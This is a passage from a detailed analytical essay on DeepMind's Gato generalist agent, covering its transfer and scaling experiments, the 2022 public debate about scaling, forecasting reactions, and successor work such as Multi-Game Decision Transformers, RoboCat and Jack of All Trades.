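- pretraining only on text and images, with no control data
- no pretraining, so that the network started from random weights

Every new mixture required a new training run, so Reed and colleagues used a 364-million-parameter version of Gato to save computation.

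| Held-out task | Input | All data compared with same domain only | Text and images only, compared with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Joint readings | Better | No benefit |
| Assembly | Joint and object readings | Slightly better | Worse |
| Apple collecting | Images | No difference | Better |
| Boxing | Images | No benefit from either; random weights did best | No benefit |

Cart-pole and assembly provide the best evidence that broad training helps. On both, the network trained on all the data learned fastest, ahead of the one trained only on data from the same domain. The advantage on assembly was small, but it appeared for every number of demonstrations. This is positive transfer across domains, but the experiment doesn't show which data caused it. Gato's data included several other collections of simulated bodies and arms, whose joint readings and forces look much more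 like cart-pole than a web page or an Atari screen does. Training on text and images alone didn't help with cart-pole, and it made assembly harder to learn than starting with an untrained network. Probably the other physical simulations helped and the remaining data contributed little, but Reed and colleagues didn't train a network on physical simulations alone to check.

In the apple-collecting task, training on other DeepMind Lab tasks was enough to approach the maximum reward of 19, which left almost no room for other data to help. Text and images did help when the network had no control data. Reed and colleagues suggested that DeepMind Lab's images look fairly natural, so skills from captioning photographs could carry over. Sourbut offered a similar explanation and proposed testing it by removing the images from pretraining and seeing whether the benefit disappears. He also suggested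 that early training on almost any data might move the network's random weights into a range from which further learning is easier, in which case some of the apparent transfer would involve no shared skill.

The Atari game Boxing is the worst result for the idea of one network for every task. A network that started from random weights did better on it than any pretrained network, including one trained on dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspected that Boxing, which shows two boxers from above, looks too different from the rest of the data. If they are right, a generalist would need to have seen something very close to each new task, since even other Atari games were not similar enough to help. *Actor-Mimic* had reported the same problem with Robotank years earlier.

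Four tasks is a small sample, and a single game can't represent Atari. The scoring was also generous. As Sourbut pointed out, DeepMind tested each network repeatedly during fine-tuning, averaged every five consecutive tests, and reported the highest of these averages. This favours networks whose scores fluctuate, since one lucky stretch sets the result. DeepMind scored all four starting points this way, so the method probably doesn't explain the large differences between them, but it makes the small ones less certain.

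He summarized the results as showing that related pretraining makes fine-tuning fast, while unrelated pretraining makes no difference or does harm. This fits the Boxing and assembly results well but slightly understates how much pretraining on photographs and text helped in the apple-collecting task.

Reed and colleagues also examined how Gato represents tasks internally. They took the numbers from halfway through the network for 11 tasks, averaged them over short stretches of each episode, and compressed them into a two-dimensional map. Episodes of the same task formed clusters, and clusters from the same domain were near each other. Cart-pole, which Gato had never seen, was next to another DM Control task. Text overlapped with captioned images, but the tasks involving actions formed their own clusters.

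This suggests that the network recognised what kind of task cart-pole was, which would help it reuse the right skills, but it doesn't show that skills passed between distant domains. Sourbut guessed that Gato mostly identifies the domain from the format of its input and then handles each domain more or less separately. If so, we would expect the map to show separate clusters. But we would also expect them if the network shared a great deal between domains, because joint readings and paragraphs differ so much to begin with.

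### Fine-tuning on the robot

The robot results look much stronger. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato on an expert's demonstrations with the five sets of unfamiliar shapes, then compared it with that expert. Gato matched the expert's success rate after only 10 episodes, both on the real robot and in simulation. It outperformed the expert and did best with 100 or 1,000 episodes, but did slightly worse with 5,000.

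They then changed the task to stacking blue on green, again with shapes that Gato hadn't seen. Every successful stack in Gato's training data had put red on blue. A person used a 3D mouse to guide the arm through 500 demonstrations in 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these demonstrations, with some simulated ones mixed in, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network that started from random weights and learned from the blue-on-green demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. This network usually moved the arm towards the blue block and sometimes lifted the block, but it almost never made a stable stack.

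Starting from Gato worked far better than starting from scratch. But Gato had already trained on thousands of real-robot stacking episodes and many more simulated ones, so it could already grasp a block and place it on another. The blue-on-green comparison therefore doesn't show whether Atari, text or any other data outside stacking contributed. Testing that would require a network trained only on stacking.

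Reed and colleagues included such a network in a further experiment on simulated stacking, using the 364-million-parameter design. It did best overall, ahead of the network trained on all of Gato's data. At that size, earlier robot data helped the robot and the other data hurt somewhat, which is the opposite of the cart-pole result.

The word "expert" in the stacking plots is also misleading, because the agent it refers to had never trained on the test shapes. DeepMind trained that agent in simulation on other shapes, then recorded it trying to stack the test shapes. DeepMind then fine-tuned Gato on those recordings, so Gato was trained on the test shapes and the expert was not. The expert is better understood as a baseline, and a method that learns from its recordings ought to beat it.

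Lee, Devin and colleagues (2022), who set up this comparison in *How to Spend Your Robot Time*, call such an agent a suboptimal teacher and study how a student can surpass it. In simulation, the teacher that hadn't trained on the test shapes succeeded on average in 59% of attempts, while one trained on them succeeded in 75%. The gap was widest on the first set of shapes, where the success rates were 36.5% and 78.9%.

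On the real robot, the teacher without that training averaged 58%. If this is the expert in Gato's plot, as the descriptions suggest, then Gato needed to gain only about 8 percentage points from the ten episodes to match it, since it had already managed 50.2% on the same shapes without fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues also trained students on 35,000 of the teacher's episodes for each set of shapes, using a form of reinforcement learning that works from recordings and gives more weight to actions that turned out well. These students averaged 70%. Reed and colleagues used this method as the upper bound in their plot.

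The objection removes most of the significance of beating the expert, but Gato's ability to adapt with so little data is still impressive. In preliminary real-robot trials on the first set of shapes, Lee and colleagues found that all their methods did poorly with fewer than 15,000 episodes, and a robot needed almost a day to perform 1,000. A network that adapts after ten episodes saves weeks of robot time. It needs earlier training, but it can reuse that training for every new set of shapes.

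### Three sizes of Gato

To find out how a larger Gato might perform, Reed and colleagues trained networks of three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. They expressed each network's score on each task as a percentage of the expert's, averaged these percentages within each domain, and then averaged the domains, so the 254 DeepMind Lab tasks together counted no more than a domain with a few tasks. After training on the same number of tokens, each larger network scored clearly higher than the next smaller one.

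Three points make a thin basis for a forecast. Scaling studies often fit a curve such as

P(N) = P∞ − k/N^c

where P is performance, N is the number of parameters and P∞ is the level that performance approaches as the network grows. The curve has three unknowns, P∞, k and c, so it can pass exactly through three points that rise by suitable amounts, and no fourth point remains to check it. The largest network was also only 15 times the size of the smallest. A forecast for a Gato of PaLM's size would therefore extend the curve far beyond the data.

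More importantly, all the tasks in this curve came from the training set. The curve shows that larger networks copied their experts more accurately, which would be expected whether or not the tasks helped each other. A network that kept 596 skills separate could produce the same curve, because a larger network has more room for each skill. Reed and colleagues published no such curve for the four held-out tasks, which they tested only at 364 million parameters.

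DeepMind compared the three sizes of Gato when fine-tuning on simulated stacking. The 79-million-parameter network was clearly worse than the others, and larger networks generally needed fewer episodes to adapt, although the middle one overfitted and got worse when trained on a single episode. This is the paper's only direct evidence that size helped Gato learn something new, and it involved new shapes in a task that all three networks had already practised.

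## What did people claim after Gato, and what did the critics reply?

The public argument began on 13 May 2022, the day after DeepMind's announcement, with the journalist Tristan Greene's article *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI* in The Next Web. Greene called Gato arguably the most impressive all-in-one system yet, but wrote that it made him fear humans would never achieve general AI. He thought DeepMind had taken the same dead-end idea as OpenAI's GPT-3 and made it more marketable. He compared Gato to "a video game console that can store 600 different games", rather than a single game that people can play in 600 ways.

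Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's authors, answered on Twitter the next day. "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote, in a thread that The Next Web printed in full. He said models still had to become bigger, safer, more efficient with computation and faster at sampling, and needed smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of input and output), "innovative data", and "on/offline" learning, from both live experience and recordings. Solving these problems "is what will deliver AGI", he wrote. He named S4, a network design for handling very long sequences, as an example of useful research, and said "philosophy about symbols" was not needed.

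The press exaggerated this claim. Cuthbertson (2022), *‘The Game is Over’*, ran under a headline that DeepMind "says it is on verge of achieving human-level AI". The headline attributed one employee's opinion to the company and turned his claim about what kind of work remained into a claim about how soon it would be finished. De Freitas had given no date. When the machine learning researcher Alex Dimakis asked him how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge can't tell the machine from a person, he replied "Far still", which Cuthbertson quoted in the same article.

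The Gato paper was more careful than either. Reed and colleagues hoped that scaling would produce a useful general-purpose agent, but wrote that nobody could expect an agent to excel at every imaginable control task, especially far outside its training data. For MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model* (2022), Melissa Heikkilä asked two of de Freitas's co-authors whether Gato was heading toward AGI. Jackie Kay compared such predictions to predicting the stock market. Scott Reed said most people in machine learning would avoid the question, though "hopefully we get there someday". Murray Shanahan, another DeepMind scientist, wrote "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe," in a comment quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind* (2022), but he saw little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation.

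### What de Freitas counted as scaling

De Freitas's list seems to address Gato's limitations. Faster sampling would make it easier to control the robot in real time, a requirement that had kept the network small. Better memory would make up for the short context window. Online learning would let the network improve through practice instead of only copying examples. So he wasn't claiming that DeepMind only needed to add parameters to Gato.

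The length of the list also makes the claim hard to test. "Smarter memory" or "innovative data" could each require a discovery as important as the transformer, and if every discovery counts as scaling once it works, no result could show that de Freitas was wrong. But he did rule out the need for researchers to build in rules for handling symbols, because he thought large networks would learn to create and manipulate symbols by themselves. And nothing on his list suggests that a fundamentally different way of learning was missing. His best-known critics disagreed with him on both points.

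Gato's results gave him some support. Larger versions had scored higher, and even the largest cost only about $49,000 to train at the on-demand price of $2 per chip-hour. A comparable estimate for PaLM was over $11 million, so there was plenty of room to spend more.

It is less clear that there was enough data. Hoffmann and colleagues' work on language models led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, the computation used to train PaLM would suit a network of roughly 145 billion parameters, more than 100 times Gato's size, trained on about 2.9 trillion tokens. Reed and colleagues had about half that much control data, and it was less varied than its size suggests. The rule may not carry over from text to games and robots, but it suggests that recordings would have run short before money did. "Innovative data" was probably the hardest item on de Freitas's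 list to meet.

Some forum writers thought Gato had removed an important obstacle at a small scale. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about scaling, recalled that networks used to be bad at learning several Atari games in parallel, and that only four years earlier even mediocre play had taken a lot of engineering. Decision Transformer had since made it plausible that interference between tasks would fade as networks grew, but nobody had shown this for so many different tasks. It was reasonable to think these might need a special design, such as separate subnetworks for different inputs, but Gato handled them with an ordinary transformer. Another participant in the discussion concluded that one of the last barriers to very large agents trained on many kinds of data was gone.

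This history is accurate, but it credits scale with some of what imitation achieved. The earlier failures came from reinforcement learning, and *Actor-Mimic* had already avoided much of the trouble by copying experts. Learning everything together still lowered performance, as the Atari specialist's better scores showed. But Gato did show that this loss stayed tolerable across 604 tasks.

### Marcus on unreliable outputs

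The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the thread almost at once. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* (2022), he used the term "Alt Intelligence" for systems that use huge amounts of data, often records of human behaviour, as a substitute for intelligence. He thought this was legitimate to study, but he objected to the belief that making such systems bigger would lead to general AI. He called this belief "Scaling-Uber-Alles", while admitting that the name was not entirely fair to de Freitas.

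He argued that networks still made the same kinds of errors even after training data had grown from megabytes to gigabytes and parameter counts from millions to trillions. They made bizarre mistakes and failed to combine familiar concepts, as critics had pointed out in 1988. He wrote that success on some problems with one strategy in no way guarantees success on all of them. He wanted researchers to borrow ideas from how people reason, acquire language and understand the physical world.

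One of Marcus's examples was DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which did poorly when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube. He used this against de Freitas's claim that big networks have no trouble with symbols. But he also noted that an earlier model did better on the same request, which suggests the mistake came at least partly from DALL-E 2's particular design. If so, it is weak evidence about the limits of scale.

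In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* (2022), Marcus discussed three captions that Gato produced for a photograph of a pitcher throwing a baseball. The first was right, the second described a man throwing a ball at a pitcher, and the third described a batter and a catcher who aren't in the picture. He concluded from these that Gato relies on rough statistical similarities to other images, without understanding what the image shows.

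The captions do suggest that Gato filled in details that usually go with baseball. Marcus was also right that nobody could trust it with critical work, since its robot arm failed to stack the blocks about half the time. But Gato was a small network that had trained on very little text. To show that scaling wouldn't help, Marcus needed to show that such errors don't become much rarer as networks grow. He cited mistakes by several systems, including DeepMind's Flamingo, which answers questions about images, but he gave no error rates. Errors could persist in newer systems and still be getting steadily rarer. Both men were extrapolating, though de Freitas at least had Gato's three-point curve as evidence.

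Marcus kept to his position. In slides from about May 2023, he repeated a line he had published in 2012, that a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He recalled the previous spring as a time when "Scale is all you need" was a slogan and ridiculing sceptics had become a meme. He thought opinion had turned by the end of 2022, as companies scaled back their promises about driverless cars and people began to worry publicly about language models.

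### LeCun on missing concepts

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on Facebook on 17 May. *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022) reproduces his post in full. LeCun began by rejecting the term AGI, arguing that even human intelligence is specialised. He preferred to talk about human-level AI and agreed that the field was making some progress toward it. He wrote that scaling was necessary but not sufficient, because "we are still missing some fundamental concepts".

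He gave a list of what machines still had to learn to do:

- learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do
- predict how their own actions will change the world
- form layered, abstract representations that allow long-term predictions
- cope with the fact that the world is only partly predictable
- predict the effects of sequences of actions, in order to reason and plan
- break a complex task into subtasks when planning

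He added that all of this should be compatible with gradient-based learning, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce an error and which DeepMind had also used for Gato. This condition separates him from Marcus, who wanted to bring explicit symbols into AI. Choe agreed with most of the list but doubted the condition, because evolution produced intelligence and evolutionary methods don't need gradients.

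LeCun's list fits Gato's weaknesses better than Marcus's examples do. Gato wasn't trained to predict the results of its actions, it had no planning procedure, and its context window was too short for long-term prediction on a robot. But scaled-up transformers don't necessarily share these weaknesses. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* later showed that the same architecture could learn to predict the results of actions, so at least one item on LeCun's list needed no new design. It is less clear whether such a network would learn the abstract, long-range predictions he had in mind.

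Part of the disagreement was about what to call the remaining work. De Freitas wrote of "smarter memory" and LeCun of representations for long-term prediction, and either could have claimed a success there for his own side. They differed more clearly on how much was known. De Freitas thought the list of problems was essentially complete, but LeCun concluded that "we have a number of obstacles to clear, and we don't know how." He thought researchers saw only the most obvious missing concepts and didn't know how many others there were, so nobody could predict how long human-level AI would take.

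He has since become more critical of the industry. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he told a conference in Paris that Meta preferred the term "Advanced Machine Intelligence" and again called for systems that learn models of the world from sensory input. In January 2026, according to NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026), he told the New York Times that the industry's heavy emphasis on large language models risked leading to a "dead end". Language models have continued to improve quickly since then. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has explicitly rejected the dead-end view. In an interview that CMSWire published, he said the only debate in his mind was whether such models are "a key component or the only component" of general AI.

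### A generalist or a bundle of specialists?

Greene's console comparison raised a different objection, that even if Gato had performed every task perfectly, it might still have been a collection of narrow skills in one system. He quoted Mike Cook, an AI researcher, who had told TechCrunch that writing and controlling a robot sound very different to people, but that for Gato, switching between them isn't all that different from GPT-3 telling English from Python code. Cook said that such a system couldn't easily learn another ten or fifty tasks, though an outsider might assume it could. In Heikkilä's article, Jacob Andreas of MIT similarly distinguished a "generalist" that does many things from a general AI that can adapt to tasks unlike those in its training.

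A forum critic compared Gato to a cloud drive full of expert networks. Prompting Gato is like picking a file from the drive, and a new task requires fine-tuning either way. As a test, the critic proposed skipping Gato's training and using all the computation to fine-tune the expert whose task is closest to the new one. If related tasks transfer best, this could work at least as well as Gato, which would then be an unnecessary step. The critic expected the best results from training on a group of related tasks, rather than on a single task or everything at once.

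Reed and colleagues didn't run that comparison. In their closest results, narrow training did better on simulated stacking, as the critic would expect, but broad training did better on cart-pole.

Another participant objected that the original experts often aren't available. The recordings might come from people, from a program too slow to control a robot, or from an agent that no longer exists. An expert trained in simulation might also rely on exact information that a real robot doesn't have. This is a good defence of learning from recordings, such as the human demonstrations of blue-on-green stacking, but it doesn't explain why the same network should also play Atari.

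The console comparison fails for tasks close to Gato's training. Installed games don't make the next game easier to install, but Gato's earlier training made blue-on-green stacking far easier to learn. The comparison holds for distant tasks such as Boxing, where earlier training hindered learning. In *Gato's Generalisation*, Sourbut wrote that he considered Gato no more general than the collection of experts behind it, although he said he was deliberately playing devil's advocate.

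A member of DeepMind's safety team was unimpressed by Gato but still expected scaling to work. In a forum discussion, this researcher called it "totally unsurprising" that a single network could learn many tasks, since a tenth of Gato's parameters would be more than enough for good performance in each of these domains. The researcher had little interest in a combined agent that was worse at most tasks and not correspondingly better at anything new, and would have been more impressed by a robot that followed an arrow drawn on a photograph, because earlier specialised systems probably couldn't do that. But the researcher also believed that the algorithms of 2020 could produce AI that transforms the world, given enough computation, engineering and data. Gato could therefore be weak evidence for scaling even if scaling works, though many people read the debate as simply for or against scaling.

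The same researcher suggested that learning transfers poorly between Atari games because a programmed game varies in only a few ways, so a network can do well by learning shortcuts that work only in that game. To handle photographs of the real world, which vary in many connected ways, a network has to learn what objects look like, and that knowledge is useful elsewhere. This explanation fits Gato's apple-collecting results, where pretraining on text and natural images helped with a 3D world. It also implies that adding more real-world data would do more for generality than adding more programmed games.

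### Copying and the source of the skill

Critics also argued that Gato's intelligence was really in its demonstrations. One forum writer expected a larger Gato with more data to improve steadily, but only because somebody would supply more recordings of skilled behaviour, which would contain most of the intelligence. This writer would have been more impressed by a system that could experiment, plan in simulation and adjust itself. Greene similarly argued in The Wire Science's *DeepMind Gato and the Long, Uncertain Road To Artificial General Intelligence* (June 2022) that a general AI should be able to obtain its own data. He compared systems like Gato to librarians who are only as good as their libraries.

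This is a fair description of Gato. Some of its experts had needed hundreds of millions of steps of practice per task, and Gato would have needed a new expert or a person to demonstrate any game that no agent had mastered.

The objection that Gato only copies recorded behaviour is weaker as an argument against the whole approach. Language models also learn by predicting what people have already written, and by 2022 GPT-3 could pick up some new text tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Copying can therefore lead to flexible behaviour if the material is varied enough. GPT-3's ability also counts against Greene's claim that no company had built an AI able to learn new things without training. Data for Gato's control tasks was scarcer than text, because people write vast amounts for their own reasons but hardly anyone records joint angles and button presses except to train a machine. De Freitas's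 list also included online learning, so he evidently didn't expect a larger system to rely on recordings for ever.

### The effect on forecasts

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, asked them to predict when somebody would announce the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system had to pass four tests, including SAT problems and a video game, and be integrated enough to explain what it was doing. Passing would have fallen well short of automating all human work.

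The forecast had been moving before Gato. By one user's account, it stood at 2032 in late 2020 and had moved as late as 2047 by October 2021. In April 2022, after a series of papers on large models, it moved earlier, from about 2042 to 2036. New forecasters may have caused some of that change. The number of forecasters grew from 284 to 354 in a month, and newcomers with earlier dates can move the median even if nobody changes their mind.

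After Gato, the median forecast dropped sharply for a second time. Hans (2022), in *Is Gato the Generalist AI We've Been Waiting For (or Fearing)?*, reported in June that it had fallen from June 2033 to January 2027. One forecaster explained that they had moved from 2034 to 2026 because Gato combined language and game playing in a single system. Their main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to do this. If the combination never became an exciting research area, they thought, the question might stay open for years after the separate abilities existed.

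That change was sensible, but it is weak evidence of how close general AI was. The forecaster took off eight years because of how Metaculus had worded the question, and could have done so without believing that Gato had learned anything more general than its experts had. Nobody knows how many others reasoned this way. Later forecasts stayed in the same range. According to The Decoder, the median was 2028 at the end of October 2022 and January 2026 in mid-2023. Around the end of 2024, when 1,554 people had contributed, the median on the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026. In his June essay, Greene guessed that general AI would arrive in the early-to-mid 2100s.

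### Hassabis and the larger Gato

Hassabis gave the clearest sign that DeepMind meant to test the scaling claim. In *Demis Hassabis*, a July 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called Gato "our most general agent" so far and "just the beginning". He said it could be "scaled up massively more than we've done so far" and that "we're in the middle of doing that". He was interested in how Gato extended prediction from the next word to potentially any action or token. He gave no size, date or list of abilities for the scaled-up version, and he didn't repeat de Freitas's claim that only scaling problems remained.

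Forum writers tried to predict what the next version of Gato would be like. In *What will the scaled up GATO look like?*, a discussion that began a few months after the interview, one participant gave 75% odds that it would have between 5 and 50 billion parameters. The same person gave 70% odds that it would show transfer in a strict sense, meaning that it would do better on most tasks than a copy trained on each task alone with the same amount of that task's data. They were also 90% confident that it would still play unfamiliar Atari games worse than people do. The second of these guesses described the experiment that the debate needed and that Gato's paper had not provided. Another participant later wrote, with high confidence, that the larger Gato would turn out to be Gemini, Google's next large model.

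## What became of the attempts to build on Gato directly?

Hassabis said in July 2022 that DeepMind was in the middle of scaling Gato up, but the company does not appear to have published a paper on a larger version covering the same range of tasks.

Later papers suggest that DeepMind didn't release a bigger version of Gato, since they would probably have mentioned one. In 2024, Gallouédec and colleagues treated the original 1.18-billion-parameter network as the only system truly comparable to their own. In 2025, *Making Universal Policies Universal*, by Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof, still described Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks. Reed and colleagues also had a poster at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024, but its abstract describes the original system.

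DeepMind may still have trained a larger Gato and kept it private, or moved the work into another project. The forum participant who identified the larger Gato with Gemini was guessing that the work had moved. Gemini is a language model that also takes in images and sound, so if the guess was right, DeepMind changed the method as well as the size of the model.

Gato's first four authors, Scott Reed, Konrad Żołna, Emilio Parisotto and Sergio Gómez Colmenarejo, later worked on RoboCat, DeepMind's robot-only system of 2023. So did Hadsell and Heess. De Freitas is not among RoboCat's authors.

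Another of Gato's authors, the DeepMind research director Oriol Vinyals, discussed how to extend it in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals*, released soon after the Hassabis interview. He said that the team "didn't quite see" learning text and learning Atari help each other, but he hoped they would in a larger network. He thought the data might need to change too. A written note could introduce an Atari game, or the action "up" could be an English phrase instead of an arbitrary number, so that the network could use what it had learned from text.

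Vinyals also said a bigger Gato would be wasteful to build because nobody had a good way to expand a trained network while keeping what it had learned. Each larger version had to be trained from scratch. DeepMind had avoided this with Flamingo by keeping the weights of a 70-billion-parameter language model fixed and adding about 10 billion parameters, mostly for vision. Vinyals considered it an open question which approach was better, but he liked the idea of reusing networks and thought it was "here to stay".

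The robot's need for fast responses did not necessarily rule out a larger Gato. A participant in *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* suggested training a 100-billion-parameter network and then shrinking it for uses that need speed. Whatever its reasons, DeepMind later published agents that each covered only part of Gato's range. For example, RoboCat controlled robot arms and SIMA played 3D video games.

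### One network for 41 Atari games

The best evidence on scaling came from a Google project that ran at the same time as Gato rather than building on it. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), Lee, Nachum and colleagues trained one transformer on recordings of 41 Atari games. Like Gato, the model learned from recorded play and used no pretrained language model, but unlike Gato, it learned from bad play as well as good.

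The recordings came from Deep Q-Network agents at every stage of their training, from near-random beginners to experts, and covered 4.1 billion steps of play. A network that simply copied all this would often play like a beginner. Lee and colleagues therefore extended Decision Transformer, which predicts actions to match a desired return. In the original version, a person has to choose that return. The new network predicts a probability for each possible return from the current screen, and a program then shifts these probabilities towards the higher ones:

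log P(R | expert) = log P(R) + κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) + constant

R is the return from this point on, counted in clipped rewards. R_low is −20, R_high is 100 and κ is 10. With these settings, a return 12 points higher gets about 2.7 (e¹) times as much extra weight. The program samples a return from the shifted probabilities, and the network predicts an action to go with it. A return to which the network gives almost no probability remains unlikely, so the program tends to pick high but plausible targets.

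The largest network, with 200 million parameters, scored 126% of human level, measured by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. The recordings scored 101% by the same measure. On some games, the network's three best runs beat the best run in the recordings. A version trained by plain behaviour cloning did worse on 31 of the 41 games. In Breakout, for example, it scored 186, while the return-guided network scored 291.

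These results weaken the objection that a network trained on recordings can never outperform the agents that produced them. When Lee and colleagues kept only the best 10% of the recordings, behaviour cloning improved, but the return-guided network did better when trained on all of them. Reed and colleagues were probably right to discard clumsy play from Gato's training data, given their method, but another method could have learned from it.

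The project also tested the effect of scale on new games, which the Gato paper had not done. The networks had 10, 40 and 200 million parameters, and performance rose with size both on the training games and after fine-tuning on five held-out ones. The 40-million-parameter network averaged 95% of human level over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the largest network's 126% is unlikely to be luck, even though it comes from a single run. But larger networks trained with conservative Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning from recordings, did no better than smaller ones and were much worse at adapting to new games.

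For fine-tuning, the researchers used 1% of the recordings of each held-out game: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. The pretrained decision transformer did best on all five. The researchers compared it with a conservative Q-learning network trained from scratch, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from the training method rather than the pretraining. But conservative Q-learning also did better with pretraining than without, which is a fair comparison because the training method is the same.

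This transfer result is better than Gato's on Boxing, where pretraining on other games slowed learning. The choice of games may explain the difference. The training set included Breakout, which resembles Pong, and several shooting games that resemble Space Invaders. All the games also used the same 18 actions and small greyscale screens.

The results also make it less likely that Gato played Atari poorly because it was too small. A network about a sixth of its size exceeded human level by this average, although it only had to learn Atari games and the researchers had picked ones on which the Deep Q-Network did well. Its play was still uneven: it scored 5 points in Bank Heist, where a network trained on many games by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 1,070. Agents trained on single games also remained better overall. The project supports the claim about scale and, among similar games,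 the claim about transfer. It provides little evidence about breadth, and Lee and colleagues warned against assuming that the results would hold outside Atari.

### Robot arms that practise

RoboCat kept Gato's 1.18-billion-parameter transformer but dropped the chat, captioning and game playing. Atari images were used only to help train the tokenizer, the part that turns images into tokens. Bousmalis and colleagues gave the network far more robot data, training it on 240 tasks with two makes of arm, the Sawyer and the Panda, in simulation and in the laboratory. They then fine-tuned it on 13 more tasks, including one with a KUKA arm and a three-fingered hand that it had never controlled.

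RoboCat receives its task as a picture of the finished job, such as an apple in a bowl, so even failed attempts are useful as examples. If the robot leaves the apple beside the bowl, the last image of that attempt can serve as its goal, and the recording becomes an example of putting an apple beside a bowl. The researchers could label recordings this way without anyone describing them.

They used this in a loop for learning new tasks:

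1. A person controls the arm remotely for 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of the new task.
2. The researchers fine-tune a copy of RoboCat on those demonstrations. The copy learns the new task but may get worse at the old ones.
3. The copy practises on a real robot and produces many more recordings.
4. The researchers add the demonstrations and the practice to the original data and train a new RoboCat on everything.

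The last step puts the new skills back into one set of weights. This addresses a weakness in Gato, whose fine-tuning left a separate network for each new task.

When a real robot practises a task, someone has to judge each attempt and put the objects back. Bousmalis and colleagues automated much of both jobs. Annotators marked the moment of success in recorded attempts, and the team used these labels to train a classifier that recognises success from camera images. To reset the objects, they paired tasks that undo each other. For example, after the robot puts a gear on a peg, it practises taking the gear off.

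The network learns by predicting recorded actions and future images, some of which now come from its own attempts. Although the robot practises, this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because no reward adjusts the weights. The paper demonstrates one full round of the loop, so it doesn't show whether the gains would continue over many rounds.

To study fine-tuning, the researchers trained a narrower RoboCat only on stacking and building tasks and held out blue-on-green stacking on the real robot. It succeeded in 0% of attempts at the new task before fine-tuning, 82% after 100 human demonstrations and 88% after 500. Gato had reached 60% with the same 500 demonstrations. Training on robot data alone therefore seems to have prepared the network better than Gato's mixture did, which agrees with Gato's own simulated stacking results. But RoboCat also differed in its goal pictures,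 its image tokens and its training to predict future images, so the data may explain only part of the improvement.

The final RoboCat's results on real robots varied widely:

| Task | Arm | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking red on blue | Sawyer | 80% |
| Stacking blue on green | Sawyer | 45% |
| Building a tower | Sawyer | 23% |
| Building an inverted pyramid | Sawyer | 17% |
| Lifting a gear | Panda | 94% |
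| Putting a gear on a peg | Panda | 77% |
| Taking a gear off a peg | Panda | 97% |
| Putting fruit in a bowl (fine-tuned) | Panda | 84% with 500 demonstrations, 84% with 1,000 |
| Fitting a toy shape into its hole (fine-tuned) | Panda | 6% with 500, 13% with 1,000 |
| Lifting a gear (fine-tuned) | KUKA | 56% with 500, 86% with 1,000 |

Some of the low figures reflect hard tasks. Even people controlling the arm managed the inverted pyramid only 52% of the time. The 45% for blue-on-green stacking is more troubling, because the narrower RoboCat reached 88% on the same task after fine-tuning. The two networks had different training data, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a skill's success rate can be much lower when it is put back into the shared network than in a dedicated copy.

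On the red-on-blue stacking benchmark, broad robot training made almost no difference to the average success rate. RoboCat succeeded in 80% of attempts, Gato in 78% and a network trained only on stacking in 79%. But RoboCat did much better than Gato on the first set of shapes, 87% to 58%, and much worse on the fifth, 68% to 96%.

The evidence for transfer is stronger on new tasks. Bousmalis and colleagues tried 59 pretrained vision networks as alternatives to RoboCat and fine-tuned the best two separately for each task. Even with 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, those two did very poorly, while RoboCat did well on most tasks with 500. The KUKA result is also impressive, because that arm and hand have 14 controls and no robot used in training had more than seven. RoboCat couldn't use the arm at all without demonstrations, but once it had some, its experience with other arms evidently helped.

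RoboCat also provides a little evidence on scale. A 364-million-parameter version matched the full-sized one on simulated stacking but fell well behind on building towers and pyramids. On towers, the smaller version did worse than vision networks trained for that one task and the larger version did better, so size mattered for the harder work. RoboCat therefore supports the claim about transfer within robotics and, to some extent, the claim about scale. But its range was limited to different arms and objects, and it left out language, which Reed and colleagues had hoped would connect unlike tasks. By the end of 2023, Google DeepMind was also testing robot controllers that started from vision-language models.

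### An open copy of Gato

Jack of All Trades, built mainly at the AI company Hugging Face, came closest to repeating the original experiment. Gallouédec and colleagues trained one network on Atari, BabyAI, Meta-World, simulated bodies, text and captioned images, but left out Gato's DeepMind Lab tasks and real robot. They released the network, the recordings, the expert agents and the code. Training took about nine days on eight graphics processors, or 72 chip-days, compared with roughly 1,000 for Gato.

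Apart from the shorter sequences, the most important design change was in how the network handles joint angles and forces. Gato sorts these numbers into bins. Jack of All Trades instead puts all the numbers of an observation into one list, adds the latest reward, and pads the list to 377 entries so that every simulated body fits the same input layer. It then predicts the numbers of an action directly and is trained to reduce the squared error.

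This is simpler and faster, but unlike bins, it can't represent two different good actions without averaging them. That may have mattered little here, because each task's recordings came from one expert, which is likely to behave consistently. It could matter more with human demonstrations.

The table gives average scores as a percentage of the expert's. The interquartile mean again leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results.

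| Domain | Jack of All Trades, interquartile mean | Jack of All Trades, ordinary mean | Gato, ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 14.1% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| BabyAI | 99.0% | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| Meta-World | 65.5% | 62.8% | 87.0% |
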